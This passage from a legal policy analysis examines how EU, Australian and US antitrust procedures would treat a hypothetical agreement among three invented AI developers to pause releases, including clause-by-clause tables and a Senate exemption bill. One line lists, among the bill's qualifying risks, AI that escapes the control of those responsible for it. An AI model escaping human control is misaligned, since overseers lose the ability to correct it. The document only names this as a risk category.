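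They would hear much less from outsiders. A small developer might first learn about the $20 million fee from the published letter, after the Commission had given its answer.

### What EU institutions have said about a pause

No EU institution appears to have said publicly how Article 101 applies to a coordinated pause.

The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has encouraged developers to slow down. In a speech on September 16, 2026, she said the EU would arrange a discussion with the major developers on how public authorities could support their efforts to "pace the frontier". According to Stanciuc's *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (2026), she gave no date for the meeting and named no companies. Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reports that she also promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the United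 Kingdom and other countries.

The speech would not help the three companies much as a defense, since encouragement from public authorities does not exempt an agreement from Article 101. If the companies discussed pacing in a meeting with the Commission and then privately agreed on release dates, they would be liable for the private agreement.

Officials responsible for competition have emphasized other concerns. laSexta's *Teresa Ribera defiende regular la inteligencia artificial en la UE* (2026) reports that two days before the speech, Competition Commissioner Ribera warned about the concentration of economic power and defended European regulation as a way to find problems with AI quickly. The headline of Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* suggests an even less favorable view of a pause. If competition reduces the risk, the three companies would have to persuade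 the Commission that their case is an exception.

A lawyer for Cedar could read the president's speech as encouragement and the other remarks as a warning. The obvious way to find out which reading is right is to request a letter.

### The same agreement on the Australian register

Alder applies to the ACCC on behalf of all three companies, and someone at Alder signs the declaration that the application is complete. The ACCC puts the application on the public register. The companies may persuade the ACCC to keep the dates and test details confidential, but readers can still see that three competitors plan to tell each other when they will release their models, which is much more information than a heater retailer would have had.

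The Australian test suits a pause better than the EU's four conditions, because the companies don't have to show that subscribers get a fair share of the benefit. But they do have to prove that the agreement makes a difference. Alder would presumably hold back a model that had failed a test on nerve agents even without an agreement, so the ACCC would not count holding it back as a benefit. It would count keeping similar models from Birch and Cedar off the market because of the agreement, if those were dangerous too.

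The ACCC would also have to consider what other developers would do during the pause. If a fourth company released an equally dangerous model in the second month, the agreement would have delayed the danger by only a few weeks.

The ACCC could attach conditions instead of refusing. It could require the companies to send their schedules only to the auditor, cap the fee at the cost of certification, and let each company restart as soon as its own models are safe. It could also approve the scheme for only 12 months, so that everyone could comment again after seeing how it worked.

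The likely treatment of each clause under the three procedures is as follows:

| Clause | Who has reason to object | EU self-assessment | EU guidance letter | Australian authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Danger tests | Experts who think the tests are poor | Lawyers see it and probably keep it | Officials see it and probably accept it | Public sees an outline, ACCC sees more |
| 2. Failure notices | Customers, if the notices reveal delays | Careful lawyers take out dates | Officials can ask for the same change | Public can comment before the ACCC limits the contents |
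| 3. Pause | Subscribers and business customers | Lawyers narrow it, or the companies take the risk | Officials may ask for narrower terms or decline to answer | Public can dispute "similar" and the joint restart, and the ACCC can set conditions or refuse |
| 4. Schedules and release dates | Subscribers and business customers | Competent lawyers remove it | Officials probably object | Public sees that the exchange exists, and the ACCC can redirect it to the auditor |
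| 5. Entry fee | Smaller developers | Lawyers may overlook it | Officials may question it without hearing from those who would pay | Smaller developers can oppose it, and the ACCC can cap it |
| Unwritten order of release | Subscribers | Lawyers don't hear of it | Officials don't hear of it | Neither the public nor the ACCC hears of it |

A good lawyer may review clause 4 as well as a public consultation would, and months earlier. The consultation adds more on the fee and the pause, where the drafters' interests differ from everyone else's.

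### Rivals that would object

The reaction to the slowdown calls of September 2026 suggests who would write to the ACCC. Within three days of Amodei's essay, the French developer Mistral accused some in the industry of exploiting the moment to strengthen their market position (Boursorama, *Appels à réguler l'IA*, 2026). Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, later called the American safety debate a cover for his rivals' "negligence" and said that Mistral would not slow down (Constantin, *'A cover for the negligence'*, 2026).

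*Europe's AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown* (Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen, Reuters, 2026) contains several objections that would apply to particular clauses of the invented agreement. Kristian Kersting, a German professor of AI, complained about a few large companies deciding for themselves what counts as dangerous and choosing their own inspectors. The three companies do this in clause 3, and the ACCC could respond by having someone else appoint the auditor. Ben Brooks of the German start-up Black Forest Labs feared that "arbitrary thresholds" separating large developers from new entrants would discourage open innovation. He was talking about enforced measures, but he could make a similar argument about the certificate.

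Clément Delangue, who runs the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, wanted the industry to accelerate but endorsed independent evaluators inside AI companies. The ACCC could learn from a submission like his that the auditor has support even among people who oppose the pause.

Some objectors would be well funded. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that competition already gives developers an incentive to build safely, according to Stanciuc. The chip maker Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*. If the sale closes, a submission from Hugging Face might reflect the interests of Nvidia, which loses chip sales when developers stop training.

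These people were talking to journalists or posting online, which takes less work than reading a five-clause draft agreement and commenting on it. But distance would probably not stop them from writing to Australia, since two American organizations sent the ACCC comments on the Google and Epic settlement.

A more serious problem is that smaller rivals may like the pause. If Alder, Birch and Cedar stop for four months, Mistral has four months to catch up. It would have good reason to oppose the $20 million fee, but no reason to complain that its strongest competitors had agreed to pause. In September the European companies mostly objected to slowing down themselves. Subscribers lose most from the pause and the exchanged release dates, but rivals have no reason to object on their behalf.

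The rivals' statements would also be evidence about the pause's benefit. Mensch's refusal to slow down suggests that other developers would carry on, which weakens the companies' case. The companies could reply by citing Daniel Abbou, the head of Germany's AI industry association, who told Reuters that European firms first had to clear a "technological backlog". If outsiders are a year behind, a four-month pause would keep a dangerous capability off the market for four months. The ACCC could raise both points with the companies at a conference.

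Outsiders can also write to the European Commission. Bologa reports that ten civil society organizations urged European authorities to investigate the Hugging Face purchase, but they knew about it because it was public. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that OpenAI disclosed its safety work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind only after several weeks, so Mistral could hardly have objected to it before then.

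### Six months in a fast industry

If Alder files in January, the ACCC has until July to decide, and its approval would normally take effect three weeks later. If Amodei was right that a disaster could be 6 to 12 months away, the review could take at least half of that time.

The delay applies only once, though, because the ACCC would approve the scheme rather than each pause. If a model failed a test two years later, the companies could stop the same day. They could also ask for interim authorization, which the ACCC granted the supermarkets' plastics taskforce in nine days.

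Interim authorization would be safer if the ACCC granted it only for the first three clauses. The companies need the pause urgently if a model fails in March, but they can wait until July to charge their competitors a fee. The ACCC may struggle to separate the terms when it has a week to decide and three chief executives are warning of a catastrophe. It might approve a definition of "similar" that turns out to cover every new model a rival could sell.

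While Alder waits for authorization, it can still withhold its own dangerous model. It needs authorization only to agree with Birch and Cedar that they will stop too.

The agreement may also change faster than the ACCC can assess it. If the companies replace a test or discover a new danger during the assessment, they may have to amend the application, and the ACCC may have to consult again. They could avoid some of this by describing how they will choose tests instead of listing them. But if the description is too vague, the public won't know what it is commenting on, and the companies could later pause almost anything and claim that the ACCC had approved it.

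### Dangerous details

The companies cannot publish everything about their tests. A list of questions that test whether a model can help make a nerve agent could also help someone make one. Even confidential filing carries a risk, because the information would then be stored on a regulator's computers as well as the developers'.

To judge clause 3, the ACCC only needs to know what kind of danger each test covers, who sets the passing score, how often models fail and who can appeal. Alder can leave the test questions out of the application. If the ACCC doubts that a test measures anything useful, an expert can inspect it at Alder's office and report back.

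Redaction would still weaken some submissions. A small developer that suspects the passing score is arbitrary cannot prove it without seeing the score, and an expert may miss something that a competitor would recognize. For example, the three companies might set the score so that their own current models just pass while a rival's slightly weaker model fails. The rival might recognize this immediately from its own test results if it could see the score.

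Clauses 4 and 5 contain no dangerous information. If the companies asked the ACCC to conceal the fee for security reasons, it should refuse.

### Whether competition officials can judge AI

Antitrust experts in the United States have questioned whether the agencies have the necessary expertise. One respondent in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) said that offsetting harm to competition with benefits of another kind was "beyond the remit and expertise of the agencies". Another wished for "more confidence that today's antitrust agencies would perform better".

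In Australia, judging such benefits is part of the ACCC's job, but that does not give its officials knowledge of biological weapons. They could bring in advisers, as they did with the aviation consultant at the 2004 airline conference, or draw on other parts of government, as they did when the health department reviewed the infant formula code. The difficulty would be finding advisers who know how the most advanced models behave and have never worked for the companies that make them.

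Officials need much less of this knowledge to assess the clauses most likely to conceal collusion. For example, they can ask why Birch needs Cedar's release date without understanding neural networks. Another respondent to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce pointed to a long history of industries setting anti-competitive standards in the name of safety, and competition officials know that history better than AI engineers do.

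Their ignorance would matter most in judging how long and broad the pause should be. If Alder's engineers testify that a problem will take four months to fix, the ACCC may have no way of knowing that six weeks would be enough. An engineer at Meta might know this and be happy to tell the ACCC. Commission officials could ask the AI Office, but they would be less likely to hear from Meta.

### Side deals and well-funded applicants

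Authorization would not protect the dinner agreement between Alder and Birch, but it might help hide that agreement. If Alder releases its model in September and Birch in October, customers may assume that the timing is related to the approved pause.

The ACCC could require the companies to hand over minutes of their meetings, but these would not cover informal conversations, such as those over dinner. It could also require the auditor to report any contact between the companies about sales or release dates. The evaluators that Anthropic plans to admit will have desks, badges and company laptops, along with the right to publish what they find, according to Constantin. This access might help them notice such contact, but they will be examining models, and the sales directors have no reason to include them in private conversations. An auditor that wants the three companies to renew its contract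 may also prefer to overlook such contact.

A rule on restarting could do more by having the auditor clear each company separately and publish the date. Anyone could then see that Birch was free to release in September but waited until October. The delay would give a customer or an investigator reason to ask why, though it would not prove an agreement. The companies could adopt the same rule under self-assessment if their lawyers thought of it.

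The applicants would also have more money than most potential opponents. They could pay economists to estimate the value of the pause and lawyers to answer every submission, while a consumer group with two employees might only be able to send a three-page letter. Meta could match their spending but would argue for its own interests. The Californian lawsuit shows that subscribers do find lawyers when they can win damages, but they can't win damages through a submission to the ACCC. Officials would have to seek subscribers' views themselves, for example by asking large business customers what a four-month delay would cost them.

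The burden of proof helps a little, since a short letter can be enough to show that the companies haven't explained clause 4.

### Approval in one country

An Australian authorization protects conduct only under Australian law. Alder, Birch and Cedar sell their models worldwide, and they can't stop training a model in Australia alone. They could have the ACCC's approval and still face a fine from the European Commission and a class action in California.

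The United States would be a particular worry. AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, but the Trump administration dismissed the idea as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Filing in Australia might even increase the companies' risk elsewhere. According to Stan, the Californian plaintiffs had only public statements to work from. In the invented case, plaintiffs could download the agreement from the ACCC's register, along with a signed declaration that the description was complete. For that reason alone, a cautious American lawyer might advise Alder not to apply.

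However, the companies could not easily ignore Australia. If they keep selling to Australians, their executives could go to prison for an unauthorized pause, which gives the executives a personal reason to want authorization. The companies could reduce the risk by leaving the Australian market, but that would look odd if they intend to defend the pause in public.

People in other countries would also get some of the benefit of publicity. A German start-up could read the application and complain to the European Commission about the fee, and American subscribers could learn about the exchange of release dates. If the companies removed clause 4 to satisfy the ACCC, they would probably remove it from the worldwide agreement too, because they could hardly keep release dates secret from each other in one country while exchanging them in another.

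But other regulators might disagree with the ACCC about clause 3, as New Zealand's did about infant formula. The three companies would then have to follow the strictest decision or give up the pause.

### Speed and continuing risk in Europe

The EU route is much faster. If Cedar's model fails a test on Monday and the lawyers have already done their work, all three companies can stop on Tuesday without asking anyone. Even if the lawyers start from nothing, they may need only days or weeks. When a danger is real and close, this speed is a strong argument for self-assessment. Getting a guidance letter is slower, as the port operators found.

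Self-assessment also gives a bad clause no lasting protection. If the lawyers leave clause 4 in, a customer can still sue over it in the third year. In Australia, if the ACCC approved the clause by mistake, customers would have no claim over it until the authorization ended. Exposure to fines should therefore make the European lawyers check the clauses they keep more carefully.

The same exposure may deter a sincere pause more easily than a profitable cartel. Suppose Cedar has a turnover of €30 billion, so the Commission could fine it up to €3 billion, and Cedar sees a 5 percent chance of the maximum fine. That adds €150 million to the agreement's expected cost. If the pause already costs Cedar €200 million in delayed sales, the legal risk raises the total to €350 million. A company that expected to earn €500 million by coordinating its releases would still expect to gain €350 million after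 accounting for the same risk.

These figures are invented, and a good authority would be less likely to fine the sincere company. But no authority has decided a case like this, so Cedar's lawyers can't promise that. A guidance letter would remove most of an honest applicant's risk of a Commission fine, but not its risk of having to pay damages.

Legal uncertainty also makes the pause harder to enforce. If Birch secretly resumes training in the second month and Alder sues, Birch can argue that clause 3 is void, and it could release its model before a court rules. In Australia, Birch could not base that argument on the prohibitions covered by the authorization, so Alder would have a better chance of holding it to the pause.

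## Designs between authorization and self-assessment

American law offers Alder, Birch and Cedar several ways to get some protection without a full authorization. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that frontier developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, because existing procedures give different degrees of protection and oversight. Senators have proposed a new procedure. In the EU, the Commission also publishes draft terms for comment, though it uses this procedure to settle investigations.

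Clause 4 of the hypothetical pause agreement, the quarterly exchange of training schedules and release dates, is a good test of these designs. A design passes if an outsider would learn about the clause before the parties exchanged their first schedules. None of the designs would reveal the agreement that the two sales directors made over dinner.

### Review letters and advisory opinions

A company can ask the Antitrust Division of the US Department of Justice whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. The Division answers in a business review letter, the closest American equivalent of an EU guidance letter. The company sends a written request with all the relevant information it has, and the Division can make its own inquiries. The Division considers only proposed conduct, not conduct already under way.

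The Division doesn't invite public comment. It publishes the request together with its answer, so subscribers could probably read about clause 4 before the companies exchanged any schedules. But the Division would already have decided by then, so anyone who objected would have to ask it to reconsider.

The letter has no fixed end date and gives weak protection. It states only what the Division intends at the time, and the Division can still sue later. It does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so it would not have stopped the subscribers in California from suing.

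The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares responsibility for antitrust with the Department of Justice, gives advisory opinions on proposed conduct that raises a new question or is of significant public interest. It publishes the request and its answer only after replying. The FTC can withdraw an opinion, but it will not take action against a company for what it did in good faith while relying on the opinion, provided the company disclosed everything and stops promptly when told.

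An article in Just Security, an online law journal, objects that both procedures "often take months", too slow when developers urgently need to work together. The agencies can choose to move faster. In March 2020 they promised to answer requests about public health in the pandemic within seven days of receiving the information they needed. Developers could also ask about a pausing scheme long before any model fails a test.

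Review letters probably suit joint testing better than they suit pauses. An article in Lawfare, another legal publication, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have tested only each other's released models in 2025 because they feared scrutiny from regulators. A letter could reassure them about testing unreleased models, since testing a rival's model need not restrict what either company sells.

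### Filings for research ventures

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act lets companies limit their legal risk by reporting a joint research venture to both agencies. They must file within 90 days of signing a written agreement, naming the participants and describing the venture's nature and objectives. The government then publishes a short notice describing the venture in general terms, but it does not approve the venture or ask for comments.

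Courts have to judge such ventures under the rule of reason whether or not the companies file. If they do file, a successful plaintiff can recover actual damages, interest and legal fees, but not treble damages. This limit does not expire, but it covers only the conduct the companies reported.

The three companies could file clause 1, under which they share tests for dangerous capabilities. They could not protect clause 3 by filing it, because the Act excludes agreements that restrict what the participants produce or sell, apart from some limits connected with the venture's own results. The Act also excludes exchanges of sales and marketing information that the research does not reasonably require, which should rule out clause 4.

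A subscriber would still not learn about clause 4. The public notice might say that three companies had formed a venture to study the safety of AI models, and it could appear months after they signed. The exclusion would help only a plaintiff who had learned of the clause some other way.

The Mercatus Center, a think tank that favors free markets, has asked the agencies to presume that genuine joint ventures in AI research benefit competition if they stay reasonably limited to activities such as research, testing and validation. This would reduce the legal risk of joint safety testing but would not require companies to publish anything more about their agreements.

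### Agreements with a government sponsor

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors when it finds a threat to the national defense. Companies that follow such an agreement can use it as a defense in an antitrust suit.

In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sponsored an agreement that let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. FEMA held a public meeting while developing the agreement and published the final text that August. But the text was a framework, and the companies discussed the details at later meetings, many of which FEMA closed to the public.

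If the government handled an AI pause the same way, outsiders would learn that three developers planned to stop work together, and could read the general terms. They would learn about clause 4 only if the published text included it. If the companies arranged to exchange schedules at a closed meeting, only the officials present could object, and they might be focused mostly on nerve agents.

Developers also cannot use section 708 unless the government sponsors their agreement, and an American administration that distrusts a pause can decline to do so. In Australia, an applicant can ask the ACCC to approve a plan even if ministers dislike it.

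In *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that states can work around a reluctant federal government by using their own authority to let AI companies coordinate on safety without breaking federal antitrust law. The Supreme Court has long allowed states to replace competition with regulation, as long as the state clearly expresses this policy and its officials actively supervise the companies. A court might ask how officials in one state could supervise a pause that affects customers in all fifty.

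State legislators could choose how much the public sees. They could copy the ACCC's public register, which might let a subscriber read clause 4 before it took effect. Or they could have a single official review the agreement in private, in which case the supervision requirement would protect outsiders only as well as that official did.

### Proposed commitments in the European Union

Under Regulation 1/2003, firms that the Commission is investigating can offer commitments that address its concerns. Before accepting them, the Commission publishes a summary of the case and the main content of the commitments, and gives outsiders at least a month to comment. If it is satisfied, it makes the commitments binding and closes the case without deciding whether the firms broke the law.

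Public consultation on commitments is much closer to Australian consultation than a guidance letter is, but it usually happens after the conduct has begun. The European Commission opened a case against a group of container shipping lines in 2013 because they had been announcing their intended price increases, which could have helped them coordinate. It asked for comments on the lines' proposed commitments in February 2016 and made them binding that July. Customers could comment on how the lines would announce prices in future, but they had already been announcing increases for years.

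If the Commission investigated the three AI companies, they might offer to send their schedules only to the auditor. Subscribers could point out a weakness in that arrangement before it took effect. They would not have had that chance with clause 4, which would already have been operating.

Commitments normally apply for a set period. If the firms break them, the Commission can reopen the case and fine the firms. It can also reopen the case if the facts change materially or if the firms supplied incomplete or misleading information. National courts can still hear claims for damages. The procedure is not meant for cases in which the Commission intends to impose a fine, so the Commission would not normally use it for a secret cartel.

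The procedure would also work where there has been no violation, though. The Commission could publish a similar summary when it receives a request for a guidance letter and wait a month for comments. This would add little to the seven months APM Terminals waited for its answer.

### The Senate's exemption bill

In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The bill would protect a coordinated pause more directly than any of these procedures by exempting two kinds of cooperation from antitrust law.

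Companies could exchange information or assistance about a serious AI security risk without notifying anyone. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI, provided they first sent a written notice to the head of the Antitrust Division. The notice would have to describe the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. The risks that qualify include:

- theft or use of AI by China or certain other countries in a way that threatens national security;
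- substantial help with developing chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- AI that escapes the control of the people responsible for it;
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of these harms.

The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a defense against foreign competitors. The announcement from Senator Adam Schiff's office, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), emphasizes distillation attacks, in which a foreign developer sends an American model millions of queries and trains its own model on the answers. Companies could stop such attacks without pausing anything, so the bill's exemption for coordinated delays is much broader than this problem requires.

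Suppose Alder writes to the Antitrust Division that new chemistry models might help people make nerve agents, and that the three companies will hold back such models until an auditor clears them. This letter would probably meet the bill's notice requirement. The bill does not require Alder to attach the agreement, so officials might never see clause 4. They would not have to approve the notice either, so the companies could stop work the same day.

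Under the bill, the government must withhold from the public the notice and anything derived from it that would reveal its substance, and can use the notice only to seek an injunction. Officials could not publish even the scope of the restriction. Some secrecy makes sense because a notice might describe a dangerous capability, but disclosing that three companies have stopped releasing chemistry models would not help anyone make a nerve agent.

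The main protection against collusion is that the companies must act for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk. The bill defines this as allowing no more than an insubstantial part of what they do to serve another purpose. If somebody sues, the companies must prove they met this condition and acted in good faith. They probably couldn't prove this for clause 4, since they could have sent their schedules to the auditor instead. A company that receives information must also have reasonable internal controls on how its staff use it.

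The bill also rules out price fixing, market division, boycotts and exchanges of price or cost information, but only in the part on sharing information. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, nevertheless said that the safeguards against price fixing and similar conduct would remain "fully intact". The part on coordinated delays relies only on the exclusive-purpose requirement. That requirement should exclude an agreement to divide up customers after the pause. It is less clear how a court would treat a joint restart, which the companies could describe as part of the safety plan even if one of them was ready two months earlier. The list of forbidden information does not cover release dates, unless a court treats them as a way to divide the market.

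The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies could not prove their purpose, or if the agreement was likely to increase AI security risks overall. For example, a pause by three careful developers might let a careless one take the lead. Private plaintiffs could still sue over conduct outside the exemption, but they would first need to know about it, and a subscriber might notice only that new models were arriving more slowly.

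The bill would therefore leave developers to assess their own agreements, as in the EU, and add a private notice to one official. Unlike an authorization, the exemption has no end date, so no renewal would prompt anyone to check whether a pause was still necessary. The exemption is better for outsiders than an authorization in that companies that misjudge an agreement can still be liable for damages.

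Here is how the designs treat clause 4:

| Design | What outsiders can read | What the companies gain | Would outsiders learn about clause 4 in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review letter or advisory opinion | The request and the answer, after officials have decided | A statement of the agency's present view | Probably, but not in time to influence the answer |
| Research venture filing | Participants and general aims, possibly months after signing | Actual instead of treble damages | No |
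| Section 708 agreement | The general terms, if the government follows FEMA's example | A defense in antitrust cases | Only if the published text included it |
| EU commitments | A summary of the case and the proposed terms | The end of the Commission's investigation | Usually not, because it would already be operating |
| Senate bill | Nothing | A defense that the companies must prove | No |

### What Congress has done

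The bill has supporters in both parties. Representatives Bob Latta, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, led a companion bill in the House. The endorsers include the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and Google, the only frontier developer on the list.

An amendment drafted for Latta in June already contained a similar exemption (House Rules Committee, 2026). It put the same burden of proof on the companies and had its own provision on keeping information from disclosure.

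Senators also tried to add an exemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as a law it must pass. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that they had secured a narrow exemption earlier in the year. Gold was writing in September, and "sought" in the headline suggests that the exemption had not survived the negotiations.

The defense bill was unfinished. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared two versions in mid-October, one passed by the full House and the other by a Senate committee. As of December 3, Congress was weighing stricter controls on chip exports in the bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). Senators could therefore still try to restore an exemption.

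The separate exemption bill had made little visible progress. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), a page from a physics organization that tracks science legislation, lists only one action, the bill's introduction on July 23. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

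Broader legislation had stalled too. In late September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan AI safety bill before the November election.

### How the administration and the experts responded

The Justice Department was wary of cooperation between AI companies well before Amodei asked for a waiver. In April, the acting head of its Antitrust Division, Omeed Assefi, said he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space" but also to make sure companies followed the rules on sharing information and collaborating, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

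In September, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that were asking for both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The two requests can be consistent, since a developer might want an agreement to cover the period before regulation arrives. But Ferguson's suspicion fits the administration's later description of the companies' bid as "moat-digging" (an attempt to keep competitors out).

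Law360 also reports that a senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether such collaborations were a problem. Developers could supply that information by requesting a review letter, and the public would eventually be able to read it.

The agencies began their inquiry into new general guidelines on February 23, 2026, by asking the public what guidance companies needed on working with competitors, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*. They had withdrawn their 2000 guidelines partly because those did not address technologies such as AI.

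ITIF wants the agencies to restore several safe harbors. One presumed that a collaboration was lawful under the rule of reason if the participants together held no more than 20 percent of each market it affected. Another protected exchanges of information that met these conditions:

- A third party collected the information.
- The information was more than three months old.
- At least five participants contributed to each statistic, and none accounted for more than 25 percent of it.
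- Nobody could identify an individual participant's data.

Clause 4 would fail all of them, because three companies would tell each other directly what they planned to do next. A lawyer at Birch could have used the list to persuade the operations manager to drop the clause. But a company that thinks it qualifies for a safe harbor files nothing, so outsiders depend on the lawyer here as much as they do in Europe.

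Antitrust experts surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, mostly preferred guidance to an exemption for competing AI firms that agree to slow down for safety. The most common view was that existing law can already separate real safety cooperation from collusion, but that companies would benefit from guidance, including prompt review letters and advisory opinions. The Chamber published the results on November 17 without saying how many people gave each answer.

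One respondent thought that Congress might write rules that new technology soon made obsolete, while agencies could amend or withdraw guidance more easily. This is a reasonable objection to a permanent exemption in a fast-moving industry. But the agencies have already withdrawn guidance without replacing it, so developers could hesitate to rely on guidance that is so easy to change.

Another respondent wanted the government to regulate AI directly, arguing that major developers had shown they lacked the right incentives. At least one respondent was open to an exemption for explicit coordination, fearing a "slippery slope" if there was neither an exemption nor guidance.

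### Structured talks instead of an exemption

In the *Washington Monthly* article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) reject an exemption and call the developers' request for one "a ruse". They still want safety talks to take place, and propose a structure for them as a stopgap until "real leadership arrives in Washington".

A structure for talks could control what companies say to each other, which the Senate bill does not do. Competitors could agree on a published agenda, have an outsider chair the meeting, and release the minutes with any dangerous details removed. This would not require a new law. If Birch's operations manager wanted to propose clause 4, she would have to do so in front of the outside chair, and subscribers could read about it in the minutes.

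The companies would also remain fully liable for anything they agreed to. A statutory exemption would instead give them a defense in court, and the Senate bill would let them hold their discussions in private. The talks are clearly safer for subscribers if the companies publish honest minutes. If they meet without an outsider and publish nothing, the structure adds little to ordinary self-assessment.

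Without an exemption, though, talks can do little to reduce the legal risk of a binding pause. The three companies could share danger tests and failure notices at a well-run meeting with modest legal risk, but a promise to stop work would still restrict output, and the published minutes would record the promise.
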